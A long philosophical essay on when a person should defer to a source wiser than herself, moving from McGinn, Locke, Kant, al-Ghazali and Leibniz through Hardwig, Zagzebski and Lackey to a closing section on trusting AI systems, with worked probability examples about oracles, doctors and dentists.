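Through introspection, a person can know her pain but not how it depends on her brain, and she can know only human kinds of experience. A general theory of consciousness would explain what bats experience when they navigate by echoes. McGinn argues that humans could not understand that part of the theory because they cannot form a concept of those experiences.

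He thinks looking at the brain does not help either. The senses show things laid out in space, and he cannot imagine any spatial property that would explain why a brain is conscious.

Scientists do infer things they cannot see. McGinn suggests that they arrived at the concept of a molecule by imagining much smaller versions of the objects around them. But he thinks that physical observations of the brain have purely physical explanations, so explaining them never requires P.

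McGinn adds that greater general intelligence would not help our descendants if they still formed their concepts from perception and introspection. A very different mind might find the answer easily, just as humans can do arithmetic that armadillos cannot.

McGinn's argument seems weakest where he treats the sources of evidence separately. He may be right that observing the brain alone would never lead anyone to P, the property of the brain that explains consciousness. But a researcher can also ask people what they are experiencing while she measures their brains, and a theory of her results would have to cover experience. McGinn could reply that she would find only which brain states go with which experiences, not why. He would then need to show that no theory could explain those correlations.

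Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, accuse McGinn of confusing two meanings of "understand". People may be unable to produce a true theory of something, or they may have the theory but be unable to grasp it intuitively. Physicists use quantum mechanics to predict the behaviour of subatomic particles very accurately, although many find it impossible to picture what the theory describes. People can also intuitively grasp a false theory, as astronomers once did with Ptolemy's theory that the Sun goes round the Earth.

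This criticism works against McGinn's argument about perception, where he asks readers to imagine something in the brain that would remove their bafflement and treats their failure as evidence that they could never perceive P. It works less well against his argument about inference, which concerns where scientific concepts come from and does not depend on anyone feeling baffled. Vlerick and Boudry acknowledge that they have refuted only McGinn's argument and have not shown that human minds are open to everything.

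### Tools, colleagues and universal explainers

In their 2020 article, Boudry, Vlerick and the physicist Taner Edis argue more broadly against permanent limits. They imagine alien anthropologists who visit Earth 40,000 years ago. The aliens observe that human brains evolved to deal with medium-sized objects moving slowly in weak gravity, and predict that humans will never understand curved space-time or quantum mechanics. Their prediction was wrong, although human biology has hardly changed since.

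Boudry and colleagues argue that tools and collaboration extend what people can understand. Geiger counters and X-ray film turn radiation that people cannot sense into signals they can. Writing adds to their memory, and mathematical models let them study a climate too complicated to work out in their heads. The scientific community understands everything that went into discovering the Higgs boson, though probably no single scientist does. Boudry and colleagues expect that if science does reach its limits, progress will become slower and more expensive rather than stop suddenly. They want anyone who declares a question permanently unanswerable to show that no possible combination of tools would help.

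That is a lot to ask, since nobody can list the tools of the future. But past success is weaker evidence than it looks. The aliens were wrong about questions that humans later answered, and if there are other questions that humans cannot even frame, those will not appear in any history of science. Boudry and colleagues accept that humans may never understand some parts of reality, and reject only confident claims about which parts those are.

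In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch calls humans "universal explainers", meaning that they can come to understand anything that can be explained. He starts from the fact that a universal computer can run any program that another computer can, given enough time and memory. He holds that all thinking is computation and that human brains are universal in this sense. A superior being could then differ from us only in speed and memory, and we can build machines to give us more of both. In his view, claiming that a being could understand things we couldn't understand even with such machines is an appeal to the supernatural.

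If Deutsch is right, McGinn is wrong, but a judge with a deadline may be no better off. A computer can carry out a billion steps in a second, and a person doing one step a second by hand would need about 32 years to do the same. She might also understand very little at the end, just as the chess beginner could work through a chess program with pencil and paper and arrive at the grandmaster's move without knowing why it was good. To conclude that people can explain anything because they can run any program, Deutsch also needs the claim that people can always invent the ideas they lack. McGinn denies that claim, and facts about computers do not settle which of them is right.

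Collaboration also requires individuals to rely on results they have not checked. Cherniak cites the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's report that journals were publishing an estimated 200,000 theorems a year, or about 550 a day. That is far more than anyone could read, so a mathematician who uses other people's theorems has to take many of them on trust. A community can know more than any of its members because they believe one another about the parts they have not checked, but each member still has to decide whom to believe.

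### Discovering, understanding and checking

Someone who cannot discover an answer may still be able to check it. A person looking for two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 could divide 8,051 by each prime number in turn, and she would succeed on the 23rd attempt, with 83. If someone tells her that the numbers are 83 and 97, she can check the answer with one multiplication.

She may also understand a claim without being able to check it. Fermat's last theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. A schoolchild can understand this, but very few people can follow Andrew Wiles's proof.

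A reasoner can check a proof without understanding it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* calls it plausible that no mathematician will ever comprehend a proof of 100 million symbols, which would fill about 25,000 pages. But if every step follows fixed rules, a computer can check them all. A person could also try. At one symbol a second for eight hours a day, she would finish in nine and a half years, probably with little idea of why the theorem was true. Even if she misread only one symbol in a million, she would make about a hundred mistakes.

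Even if McGinn is right that humans can neither discover nor understand the true theory of consciousness, they might be able to test it. Suppose a superior source gave a group of doctors the theory and instructions for calculating its predictions from brain scans. The doctors could use it to predict which patients under anaesthetic would later report having been awake, and then ask the patients. If the predictions kept failing, the doctors would have good reason to doubt the theory or the instructions. If the predictions kept succeeding, they would have some reason to rely on the theory without understanding it. But a false theory that made the same predictions would pass the same tests, so the doctors could not tell which one they had been given.

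## Reason as the final test of any claim

Doctors who tested a theory of consciousness that they could not understand would still rely on their own reason. They would have to choose which predictions to test, and decide whether each one had failed and how many failures would justify rejecting the theory. People who treat reason as the final test say that nobody can avoid relying on their own reason, however superior the source of a claim.

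Suppose a woman decides to stop judging medical claims for herself and to believe whatever her doctor tells her. She still relies on her own judgement. She used it to choose this doctor instead of a herbalist, she uses it to work out what his instructions mean, and she would presumably use it to stop believing him if he told her to drink bleach. Even under preemption, in which the source's view replaces her own reasons, she must first choose the source. She could ask someone else whom to trust, but then she would need a reason to trust that person.

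In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, Locke compared a man who gives up reason to make way for revelation to one who puts out his eyes to see a distant star better through a telescope. A telescope shows people things they could not otherwise see, but they still need their eyes to use it.

This argument shows that the woman has to use reason at some point, but not that she should check every claim her doctor makes. Locke worked out how much a judge should check in an extreme case, where the source is God, who knows everything and never lies.

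### According to, above and contrary to reason

Locke sorted propositions into three kinds. A proposition is according to reason, such as the existence of one God, if people can find it true or probable by working from ideas they got through their senses or by observing their own minds. It is contrary to reason, such as the existence of several gods, if it is inconsistent with their clear and distinct ideas. It is above reason, such as the resurrection of the dead, if they cannot work out from their ideas whether it is true or even probable.

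Locke's division of claims into those according to, above, and contrary to reason does not depend on his examples, which readers who reject his proof of God's existence will sort differently. It is according to reason that 17 is prime and contrary to reason that 17 is even. Whether Julius Caesar sneezed on his tenth birthday is above reason for anyone alive today, because no evidence survives.

A claim can also be above one person's reason and within another's. Locke recalled that before the discovery of algebra, people could hardly believe that a human being had found some of the ancient mathematical proofs.

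Some things may be so far above people that no source could explain them in words. A source that speaks to people in ordinary language can tell them new facts, but Locke thought it could not give them new basic ideas, because words only call up ideas the hearer already has. He imagined that God showed one man what creatures on Jupiter or Saturn perceive with a sixth sense. The man could not pass this on in words, any more than a sighted person can convey a colour to someone born blind.

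### What the judge must decide about a revelation

Locke believed that whatever God reveals is true. But a person who receives a message can use only his reason to decide whether it came from God and what it means. Suppose he is 95% sure that a message is from God and 90% sure that, if it is, he has understood it. The chance that the message is genuine and he has understood it correctly is 0.95 × 0.90, or about 86%. The fact that God never lies cannot give him more confidence than that.

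Most believers are in a weaker position, because they learn of a revelation from other people or from a book. Locke pointed out that nobody who reads about the flood is as sure of it as Noah, who saw it. The reader can see that the story is in a book people attribute to Moses, but he did not see Moses write it.

Locke's rule for conflicts follows from this. If a supposed revelation contradicts something a person knows with certainty, he must reject it, because he cannot be as certain that God said it or that he has understood it. Locke's example is the claim that one body is in two distant places at once. A person should believe an evidently genuine revelation if it conflicts only with something probable, or if it concerns something above reason, where he has nothing else to go on. As the philosopher Alvin Plantinga explains in *Revelation*, Locke required it to be probable that God revealed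 the doctrine, but did not require the doctrine itself to be probable on other grounds.

Locke used no numbers, but a simple model shows why the rule is reasonable. Suppose a woman asks an oracle a yes-or-no question. A genuine oracle is always right, while an impostor answers by tossing a coin. Before asking, she thinks there is a 70% chance that the oracle is genuine and a 5% chance that the true answer is "yes". The oracle says "yes".

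In 2,000 such cases, the oracle is genuine in 1,400 and says "yes" in the 70 where that is true. In the other 600, an impostor says "yes" 300 times and is right in 15 of them. Of the 370 times she hears "yes", it is true in only 85, or 23%, so she should still believe that the answer is "no". Her confidence that the oracle is genuine should also fall from 70% to 19%, because only 70 of the 370 "yes" answers come from a genuine oracle.

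If she had been 99% sure that the oracle was genuine, the same answer would have raised the chance of "yes" from 5% to 91%. Strong evidence about the source can therefore overcome a probable opinion, as Locke said. But if she had been certain that "yes" was false, hearing it would have proved that the oracle was an impostor, however sure she had been that it was genuine.

The rule therefore lets the judge reject claims that contradict what she knows, and authenticate a message. It does not let her establish for herself the truth of anything above reason. Suppose one holy book says that a third of the angels rebelled and another says that a quarter did. Neither claim contradicts anything she knows, so she cannot reject either on that ground, although they cannot both be true. She can choose between them only by finding out whether either book came from God.

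Weinberg takes this separation further. On her reading of Locke, if God has revealed that the dead will rise, our ordinary experience of death should not weaken our belief that they will, since that experience has no direct bearing on a matter above reason. But it can still bear on whether God revealed it. In the oracle model, the woman's doubt about "yes" gave her a reason to suspect the oracle. Someone who has never known a dead person to come back has a similar reason to ask for better evidence that the message is genuine. Locke could reply that reason gives no probability, high or low, to such a claim, but that seems hard to maintain about events as familiar as death.

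### Feeling certain that a message is genuine

In 1700 Locke added a chapter on enthusiasm to the *Essay*. The word then meant a mistaken conviction that God had inspired you. Boespflug and Pasnau's *Locke on Enthusiasm* describes the position he was attacking. Robert Barclay, the leading Quaker theologian, held that inward revelation never contradicts sound reason but does not need to be tested by it. He thought such revelation compels a well-disposed mind to agree, just as the basic principles of logic do.

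Locke replied that these believers had confused feeling sure that something is true with perceiving that God put it into their minds. A man whose only evidence of revelation is the strength of his conviction is reasoning in a circle, believing the claim because it is a revelation and thinking it a revelation because he believes it. Conviction can also be mistaken, as St Paul's was when he thought he was right to persecute Christians. And since people on opposite sides feel equally sure, treating conviction as proof would imply that God had revealed contradictory claims.

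The conviction therefore needs outside support. Locke noted that Moses saw a bush burn without being consumed and heard a voice from it, but that Moses did not think this was enough to authorize him until God also turned his rod into a serpent.

Miracles are weaker evidence for a judge who knows little. Weinberg quotes Locke, who elsewhere defined a miracle as an event that the spectator cannot comprehend, thinks contrary to the course of nature, and takes to be divine. Thomas Hobbes had already observed that the same event could be a miracle to one person and not to another, since ignorant people marvel at things that others know to be natural. The less a judge understands, the more easily a merely cleverer source can impress her with a sign.

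Boespflug and Pasnau raise a deeper difficulty about why Locke trusts reason. Locke thought people know the simplest truths, such as that a circle is bigger than one of its arcs, by just seeing that they are so. To explain why they should trust this, he wrote that such knowledge is irresistible and forces itself on the mind like bright sunshine. Barclay had defended the inner light in almost the same way. Locke answers that the mind perceives how the ideas of a circle and an arc are related, but perceives no such connection between God and an impulse to preach. Boespflug and Pasnau doubt that this settles the matter, since both sides may be appealing to how an experience feels.

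People who compare a circle with its arc get the same result, while people who consult an inner light often disagree, as Locke pointed out. This supports Locke by giving a judge a reason to trust the first group's feeling of certainty more than the second's. It would not convince someone who doubted reason altogether, because weighing agreement and disagreement is itself reasoning.

### Kant on recognising a superior

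Immanuel Kant argued in *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysics of Morals* that people cannot learn what morality is from examples, because they must already have moral principles to judge whether someone deserves to be a model. He applied this even to Jesus, the "Holy One of the Gospels", whom people must compare with their own ideal of moral perfection before they can recognise him as perfect.

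This argument works better for moral perfection than for other kinds of superiority. A beginner can tell that a grandmaster is better at chess than she is because he keeps winning, even if she has no idea what perfect play would be. Moral goodness has no such agreed measure, so someone who claimed to be morally perfect could not prove it by his results unless people already had some view about which results were good.

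Kant's other argument concerns Abraham, who in Genesis prepares to sacrifice his son Isaac at God's command. Palmquist and Rudisill (2009), in *Three Perspectives on Abraham’s Defense against Kant’s Charge of Immoral Conduct*, quote Kant's discussion of the case in *The Conflict of the Faculties*. Kant argues that if God really spoke to someone, that person could never know it was God, because nobody can identify an infinite being through the senses. But the person could sometimes be sure that it was not God. If the voice commanded something immoral, he would have to consider it an illusion, however majestic it seemed.

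Palmquist and Rudisill explain the first half with railway lines. Someone standing between two lines, one a thousand miles long and the other infinitely long, would see both shrink to a point in the distance and could not tell by looking which is infinite. Similarly, a chess beginner might lose every game to a strong club player and every game to a grandmaster. She can tell from the results that both are better than she is, but not which of them is better. She could find out by having them play each other, but nobody could test God this way.

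Kant thus holds that the judge can rule out that a message comes from God but can never confirm that it does. Locke thought that miracles could confirm it. If Kant is right, they can show at most that the source is very powerful. But most judges do not need to know that a source is infinite; the woman with the oracle, for example, only needed to know how often it was right.

The second half of Kant's argument compares two certainties, as Locke did. As Bernard (2015) sums it up in *What Did Abraham Actually Know?*, we know murder is wrong but can never be sure that we received God's words or understood them accurately. Kant used the same reasoning against an inquisitor who condemns a heretic to death because he believes God has revealed a duty to do so.

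Palmquist and Rudisill, who imagine a trial in which they are Abraham's lawyers, think Kant did not do justice to what the scriptures report about Abraham's reasons. A more general objection is that people have been certain of moral views that were badly wrong, and a morally wiser source would have seemed wicked to them. A slaveholder who was sure that helping a slave escape was theft would have rejected a voice that told him to do it.

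Kant's veto is easier to defend when the command is to do something terrible that cannot be undone. If Abraham wrongly refuses, God can speak to him again or give him better evidence, but if he wrongly obeys, Isaac is dead. This makes refusal sensible even for someone less sure of his moral views than Kant was. It doesn't excuse the slaveholder, because keeping a person enslaved also does terrible harm.

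### Al-Ghazali's higher judge

Locke and Kant assumed that a person can rely on reason where it gives a clear answer. The Persian theologian Abu Hamid al-Ghazali (1058–1111) had questioned this six centuries earlier in *The Deliverance from Error*, an account of his search for knowledge he could not doubt. He began with arithmetic as his standard. If someone claimed that three is more than ten, and turned a stick into a snake to prove it, al-Ghazali would wonder how they had done it but would not doubt that ten is more than three.

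He then asked whether the senses met this standard. A shadow looks still, but anyone who comes back an hour later finds that it has moved. A star looks as small as a coin, but geometry shows that it is larger than the Earth. In both cases reason had corrected the impression his eyes gave him.

This made him suspicious of reason too. He had trusted his senses until reason corrected them, and without reason he would have trusted them still. Perhaps there was a higher judge that would correct reason in the same way if it appeared. That it had not appeared did not prove that it could not exist. Dreams made the worry stronger, since a dreamer believes things and discovers only on waking that they had no basis. Waking life might be a dream compared with some other state.

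Al-Ghazali could not refute his doubts about the basic truths of reason, because any proof would have had to use those truths. He wrote that his doubts lasted almost two months, until God restored his trust in reason by casting a light into his heart, not through an argument.

Weinberg discusses a similar worry about Locke's theory, raised by the philosopher Nicholas Jolley, that reason might systematically distort reality, like the curved mirrors in an amusement park. She thinks Locke goes as far as anyone can towards justifying reason from within its own limits, but does not claim that this removes the worry entirely.

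Al-Ghazali's argument shows that reason may be open to correction even if no one can imagine the correction, but it gives much less help in deciding what to believe instead. Reason needed observation to correct the senses. Al-Ghazali had to look at the shadow again to find that it had moved, and astronomers calculate the size of a star starting from things they have seen. People accept these corrections because they can follow them and because the corrected view explains why the first one was mistaken. If a higher judge corrected reason in this way, people could understand and check the correction, so they would still be using reason to accept it. If it gave them only a new feeling of certainty, they would be in the same position as Locke's enthusiasts.

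Al-Ghazali still gave reason a role. Later in the book he describes prophecy as a stage beyond reason, in which people perceive things that reason cannot reach, just as reason reaches things that the senses cannot. Reason leads a person to the prophet as someone might lead a blind man to a guide or a patient to a doctor. After that, the person uses reason only to understand what the prophet has prescribed. This is close to Locke's view that a person must use reason to authenticate a message and interpret it, and al-Ghazali's remark about the stick suggests that he would also have rejected any claim that contradicted arithmetic.

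### Leibniz on comprehending a truth and defending it

The French philosopher Pierre Bayle argued that reason raises unanswerable objections to some Christian doctrines, above all the doctrine that a good God made a world containing evil. He thought Christians should believe these doctrines anyway. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz replied in the preliminary discourse to his *Theodicy* (1710).

Leibniz thought Bayle's position was inconsistent. If an objection to a doctrine is truly unanswerable, its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them. The objection is then a proof that the doctrine is false, and nobody can reasonably believe a doctrine while admitting that there is a proof against it.

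But Leibniz argued that answering an objection takes far less than understanding the doctrine. Comprehending a truth means seeing how and why it holds, while defending it only requires showing that some premise of the objection has not been proved or that some step does not follow. Suppose someone tells a chess beginner that the grandmaster's plan must fail because giving up the queen leaves White with weaker pieces, and the player with weaker pieces always loses. She can answer the objection by pointing out that players with weaker pieces sometimes win, even though she still has no idea why this plan works.

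The distinction lets Leibniz say that a truth can be above reason without being contrary to it. He also separates necessary truths, whose denial is a contradiction, from laws of nature, which God could suspend. A claim is contrary to reason only if it conflicts with a necessary truth, so one that conflicts only with ordinary experience may be above reason. By this standard, the king of Siam could not reject the claim that water turns solid as contrary to reason, since nothing in logic prevents it.

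Leibniz's rule favours the source, because a defender can nearly always find a premise that nobody has strictly proved. A swindler could use the same method to defend a false story for years. A successful defence shows only that the claim has not been refuted. The beginner's reply gave her no evidence that the grandmaster was right, and her reason to believe him was still his record. Leibniz similarly thought that believers needed evidence for the truth of Christianity before they took its mysteries on trust.

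His rule also needs care when the judge is less capable than the source. Bayle called some objections unanswerable, but a limited judge usually knows only that she cannot answer them, and an answer may still exist.

### When a veto is safe

A judge can wrongly reject a claim because it seems to contradict something she knows. Al-Ghazali gives the example of someone who has never seen fire and hears of a thing no bigger than a grain that can eat a whole town and then eat itself, leaving nothing behind. He will call this absurd, because the description sounds contradictory if he is thinking of the way an animal eats.

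Sometimes a claim seems to contradict itself only because of a hidden premise. Suppose a superior source had told Locke that two distant bells rang at the same moment for one traveller and at different moments for another, and that neither traveller was mistaken. He would probably have called this a contradiction. Albert Einstein's theory of relativity, published in 1905, implies that it can happen when the travellers are moving relative to each other. The statement contradicts itself only if events that are simultaneous for one person must be simultaneous for everyone, which the source never claimed.

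Even very good reasoners can extend a principle beyond the cases where it holds. Every whole number can be paired with its double, so there seem to be as many even numbers as whole numbers, although the even numbers are only a part of them. Leibniz concluded that there could be no infinite number, because a whole must be greater than its part. In the late nineteenth century Georg Cantor developed a theory of infinite numbers in which the two collections have the same size. Early versions of the theory led to contradictions because they put no limit on which collections could exist. Mathematicians built on the stricter axioms that Ernst Zermelo published in 1908, and nobody has found a contradiction in the resulting theory, where the two collections still have the same size. The principle about wholes and parts holds for finite collections, but Leibniz had applied it to infinite ones as well.

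Locke partly recognised this danger. He observed that people have clear ideas of ordinary numbers and never run into contradictions about them, but that their imperfect idea of infinity leads them into difficulties. He also wrote that even people who sincerely follow reason often see only one side of a matter, a defect he thought no one was free from. So a veto is safer in arithmetic than in questions about infinity, time or the mind, where people's ideas are less clear. It is also safer when the contradiction takes one step to see than when it takes fifty because, as Locke recognised, each extra step in a proof is another chance to make a mistake.

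In the oracle model, suppose the woman is almost certain that "yes" is contradictory but allows a one-in-a-thousand chance that she is wrong. If she was 99% sure that the oracle was genuine before it answered "yes", the chance that "yes" is true is now only 17%, so she should still reject it. If she was 99.99% sure, the chance is about 95%, and she should accept that she has probably made a mistake. Her veto is absolute only if she could not possibly be wrong about the contradiction. Otherwise she has to compare how often she is wrong about apparent contradictions with how likely she is to have misjudged the source.

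In simple arithmetic, a person nearly always has better grounds for trusting her own reason than for trusting a source that contradicts it. The student who missed the false step in the proof that 2 = 1 would be right to reject the proof even if a famous mathematician had given it to her, because she has much better grounds for thinking that 2 is not 1 than for thinking that every line is correct and the mathematician was serious.

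In harder cases she can write out the contradiction in full, starting from the source's own words and marking every premise she has added. Someone who did this with the two bells would find the assumption about time and could ask whether the source accepts it. If the source accepts every premise and the contradiction remains, she can safely reject at least one of its statements. If one of the premises is her own, and she holds it only because she has never seen an exception, she has reason to doubt the source's claim but not enough to reject it.

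A judge who uses her veto this carefully will not reject many claims, since even an invented story can be consistent.

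## Deferring to a source known to be better

Suppose a doctor tells a woman that her irregular heartbeat is harmless. His claim doesn't contradict itself or anything she knows, so she can't rule it out. She also knows, however she learned it, that he is much better than she is at such questions. She could still read a few articles about the heart and make up her own mind, but the philosopher John Hardwig thought this would be less rational than believing the doctor.

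### Good reasons at second hand

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) lists things he believes without having the evidence for them, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because of its carburettor. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them. He argues that a person has good reasons to believe something if she has good reasons to believe that somebody else has good reasons to believe it. A patient who believes her doctor's diagnosis of a heart condition has reasons that concern his training and the tests he ran rather than her heart. Learning of his diagnosis does not strengthen the medical case for it. If she tells her brother and he believes her, he depends on the doctor too, and somebody in the chain must have looked at the evidence.

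Hardwig thought it rational to defer to experts even for people who could never understand the evidence. He had struggled with calculus as a student and suspected that he could never follow the mathematics of relativity, but he thought it rational to believe the theory. If people had to check a claim themselves to believe it rationally, they would become less rational as their society learned more, since each of them could check a smaller share of what it knew.

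Kant told people to think for themselves. Hardwig called this a romantic ideal, because anyone who followed it on every subject would end up with crude and untested beliefs. A patient can raise objections with her cardiologist, but she should let him decide whether they are any good, and she may have to accept that an objection fails even if it still seems good to her. She can refuse to defer if she has reason to think he is biased, lying or protecting a colleague. These suspicions matter more to her than to another cardiologist, who could test his arguments. If the experts disagree and she cannot rank them, Hardwig thinks she should suspend judgement or, if she has to choose, admit that her choice has no rational basis.

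Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a physics article from 1983 with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent about 50 person-years collecting the data, and five groups then searched more than two million photographs to find 47 events of the kind they wanted. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the article. Hardwig concludes that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or the group knows the result but none of its members does.

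### Replacing one's own reasons

The patient may have her own reasons to doubt the doctor, such as the fact that her uncle died after a doctor told him the same thing. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski argued in a 2012 book that if the doctor is an authority for the patient, his opinion should replace these reasons. Zagzebski adapted the idea from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. In Raz's theory, a driver who accepts the law's authority stops at a red light because the law requires it. She may know that she is in a hurry and that a fine would be expensive, but she does not consider either when deciding whether to stop.

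Baril's review of *Epistemic Authority* describes Zagzebski's other conditions. The patient's reason to believe the doctor does not depend on what his opinion is, so if he had called the heartbeat dangerous, she would have had reason to believe that. She is justified in treating him as an authority if she conscientiously judges that she is more likely to form a true belief, or one that will survive her own reflection, by believing him than by working the question out herself.

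Arnon Keren also defends preemption, but he thinks Zagzebski follows Raz too closely. A government can give people a reason to drive on the left just by ordering them to. Keren argues in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief* that an expert cannot create a good reason for belief in this way. A doctor can pass on a good reason for his diagnosis only if he has one. If he doesn't, he gives his patient only a misleading reason.

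Raz's main argument for preemption concerns how often the judge is wrong. If she forms her own opinion and then gives the authority's opinion some extra weight, she is wrong as often as the authority when she ends up agreeing with it, and as often as she was before when she keeps her own opinion. Raz concludes that she can match the authority's record only by letting its judgement replace hers every time.

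Zagzebski supports this with experiments in which a light flashes green 75% of the time and red the rest. Rats learn to choose green every time, so they are right 75% of the time. People tend to choose green about 75% of the time, and if their choices are unrelated to the flashes, they are right only 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5% of the time.

### How often the source is right when the two disagree

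Suppose the source and the judge answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The source gets 95% right and the judge 60%. Their errors are independent, so the judge also gets about 60% right on the questions the source gets wrong.

| | Judge right | Judge wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Source right | 570 | 380 |
| Source wrong | 30 | 20 |

The judge and the source disagree on 410 questions, and the source is right on 380 of them, or 93%. If the judge kept her own answer in every disagreement, she would get 350 more questions wrong than if she switched.

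The judge's own view should never change which answer she picks, but it should still change how sure she is. When she and the source agree, they are right on 570 questions out of 590, or 97%. If a second opinion is worth paying for only when the chance of a mistake is above 5%, she should pay for one only when she and the source disagree. If she replaced her own reasons completely with the source's answer, she would be 95% sure in both cases and could not tell when to pay for a second opinion.

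Errors are often not independent, because some questions are hard for everyone. At one extreme, the judge is wrong on all 50 questions that the source gets wrong. They then disagree on only 350 questions, and the source is right on every one. But their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent. They are both wrong on 50 of the 650 questions they agree on, so a shared answer is right 92% of the time, less often than the source's answers overall. A student who learned the subject from the source's textbook might be in roughly this position.

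At the other extreme, the judge is right on all 50 questions that the source gets wrong. The two then disagree on 450 questions, and the source is right on 400 of them, or 89%. In general, if both are wrong on b questions, the source is right in 400 − b disagreements and the judge in 50 − b, so the source is right more often whatever b is. Raz was therefore right that a judge who knows only the two overall records should side with the source every time.

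But suppose she feels sure about 100 of the questions and gets 98 of those right, while the source gets 95. If their errors are independent, the source is right in only 28% of their disagreements about these questions, so she should keep her own answers and get three more right than she would by deferring. If she is overconfident and gets only 80 of the 100 right, the source is right in 83% of the disagreements, and she gets 15 fewer right by keeping her own answers. Whether she should defer on these questions therefore depends on how often she is right when she feels this sure, which many people have never checked for themselves.

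The figures also hold only if the source says what it thinks. Suppose a dentist who charges for each filling examines 1,000 teeth, half of which need one. His private opinion is right 95% of the time, but he recommends a filling for 40% of the teeth he thinks are healthy. He recommends 700 fillings, of which 485 (69%) are necessary. Of the 300 teeth he leaves alone, 285 (95%) are healthy.

A patient whose own judgement is right 60% of the time should treat a dishonest dentist's two kinds of advice differently. When he advises leaving a tooth alone and she thinks it needs a filling, he is right 93% of the time, as an honest dentist would be. When he advises filling a tooth that she thinks is healthy, he is right only 60% of the time. If he recommended a filling for every tooth, he would be right in just 40% of their disagreements, and she would do better to trust her own judgement, even though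 he knew far more about teeth.

### Authorities and advisers

Jennifer Lackey thinks that people should never set their own reasons aside completely. In *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, she imagines a churchgoer who regards her pastor as an authority on morality and hears him say that women are morally inferior to men. The churchgoer has plenty of evidence that he is wrong, but under preemption his word replaces that evidence.

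Zagzebski anticipated this kind of objection. She argues that if a doctor told a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of her life, the patient would trust her belief that he was a good guide to her health less than her belief that the dose was too high. He would then stop being an authority for her. Lackey answers that the patient can recognise the advice as outrageous only by weighing it against what she already knows, and preemption rules out that weighing.

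Lackey seems right about this. The woman with the oracle could become suspicious of an unlikely "yes" only because she still took her own view of the question into account.

Lackey also objects that preemption would make it rational for people in a cult or a white supremacist group to believe their leaders, since the group has shaped the beliefs they use to choose an authority. This is a problem for Zagzebski, especially where she counts a belief as justified if it will survive reflection. But weighing evidence may not help these people much either. Someone who has heard only what the leaders wanted her to hear could weigh it all carefully and still agree with them.

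Preemption has other problems. Two authorities may contradict each other, and the judge cannot let both replace her own reasons. If she loses faith in an authority after many years, she may have little else to base her judgments on, because she never looked for other evidence or thought about the evidence she had.

Lackey then responds to Raz's argument about track records. Even if a judge should always follow the authority, Lackey argues, the judge can do so by giving its opinion enough weight to always win, without letting it replace the judge's own reasons. The arithmetic supports this, because a judge who weighed the two opinions correctly would pick the source's answer in all 410 disagreements. The person in Raz's example does worse only because he gives the authority too little weight.

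Lackey goes further and says the judge would do even better by following the authority except when she is certain, or knows, that it is wrong. This is true of the judge who was right about 98 of the 100 questions, but not of the one who was right about 80. If she departed from the authority only when she knew it was wrong, she would never lose a correct answer, but she would have to tell knowing from merely feeling sure. Hexsel's *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior* defends a narrower form of preemption that allows rational disagreement with an authority in a limited range of cases.

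Lackey proposes instead that we treat experts as advisers, whose testimony we weigh with all our other evidence. Courts already expect jurors to do this with expert witnesses. An adviser should also be able to explain her view. In one of Lackey's examples, an oncologist tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer. She heard the diagnosis from a competent colleague who had no time to give her any details. The diagnosis is correct and the oncologist may well know that it is, but Lackey thinks she should not simply assert it, because she could not answer the patient's questions.

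Hardwig's complete novice is a harder case. A juror who knows nothing about gunshot residue has no evidence to weigh against what a forensic scientist tells her. Lackey replies that the juror may still have evidence that the scientist is reliable, and can reasonably give it so much weight that she believes whatever the scientist says. Lackey and Zagzebski would then agree on what the juror should believe, but would disagree about what she should do if she later learned something about gunshot residue.

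Lackey adds that a judge who can't tell which of two experts is right can still tell which one listens better and explains things more clearly. That helps if the judge wants to understand a difficult decision, but an expert who does both can be wrong, and a fraud has a strong incentive to listen well.

Some people want more from their beliefs than truth. Baril suggests that working out one's own moral and religious beliefs, and understanding the reasons for them, may be an important part of living well. A person who took all these beliefs from a wise adviser might make fewer mistakes but still miss something she cared about.

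### Deferring to AI

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, asks whether people should treat AI systems as authorities too. He thinks some may qualify, because they are more accurate than human experts in certain narrow fields, find patterns in data that no person could, and already advise people as experts do. They don't get tired, and he argues that they can improve faster than a person can. If a good enough record justifies preemption, it should do so for these systems too.

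Lange nevertheless rejects preemption for AI, because he thinks that the standard objections to it become stronger.

Human authorities sometimes overlook a fact that a layperson knows. Lange expects people to assume that an AI system that is usually right has already taken their information into account. People also find it hard to leave a community that has taught them to trust the wrong authorities. Lange thinks leaving may be even harder when software chooses what they read, and when the AI system shows none of the hesitation or muddled reasoning that might reveal a bad human expert.

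He still worries about a doctor who drops her own reasons for a diagnosis and accepts an AI system's output instead. A colleague who disagreed could have told her something about why. If the system gives no reasons, she has no new ones to replace those she gave up.

Many chatbots now display a chain of reasoning before they answer. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that such displays encourage people to see the system as humanlike and superior, and to defer to it. If so, the displayed reasoning could make people more trusting without making them better at spotting mistakes.

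Lange proposes that an AI system's output should count as one reason among the user's others. In practice, she should defer by default but withhold or reconsider her deference under any of four conditions. Suppose a doctor uses a system that classifies photographs of moles:

- The question lies outside the field in which the system has proved reliable. Its developers tested it only on adults, and the patient is a child.
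- There is evidence of bias or repeated errors. The system keeps missing cancers on dark skin.
- A comparably reliable authority disagrees. A dermatologist with an equally good record thinks the mole is harmless.
- The user has relevant evidence that the system probably did not consider. The patient mentions that he drew on the mole with a pen that morning.

When the judge has a fact that the source lacks, she can often pass it on. The chess beginner could tell the grandmaster that the king had already moved, and the doctor can clean off the ink and take another photograph. The doctor then has good reason to defer to the new answer, because the system now has her information as well as its own advantages.

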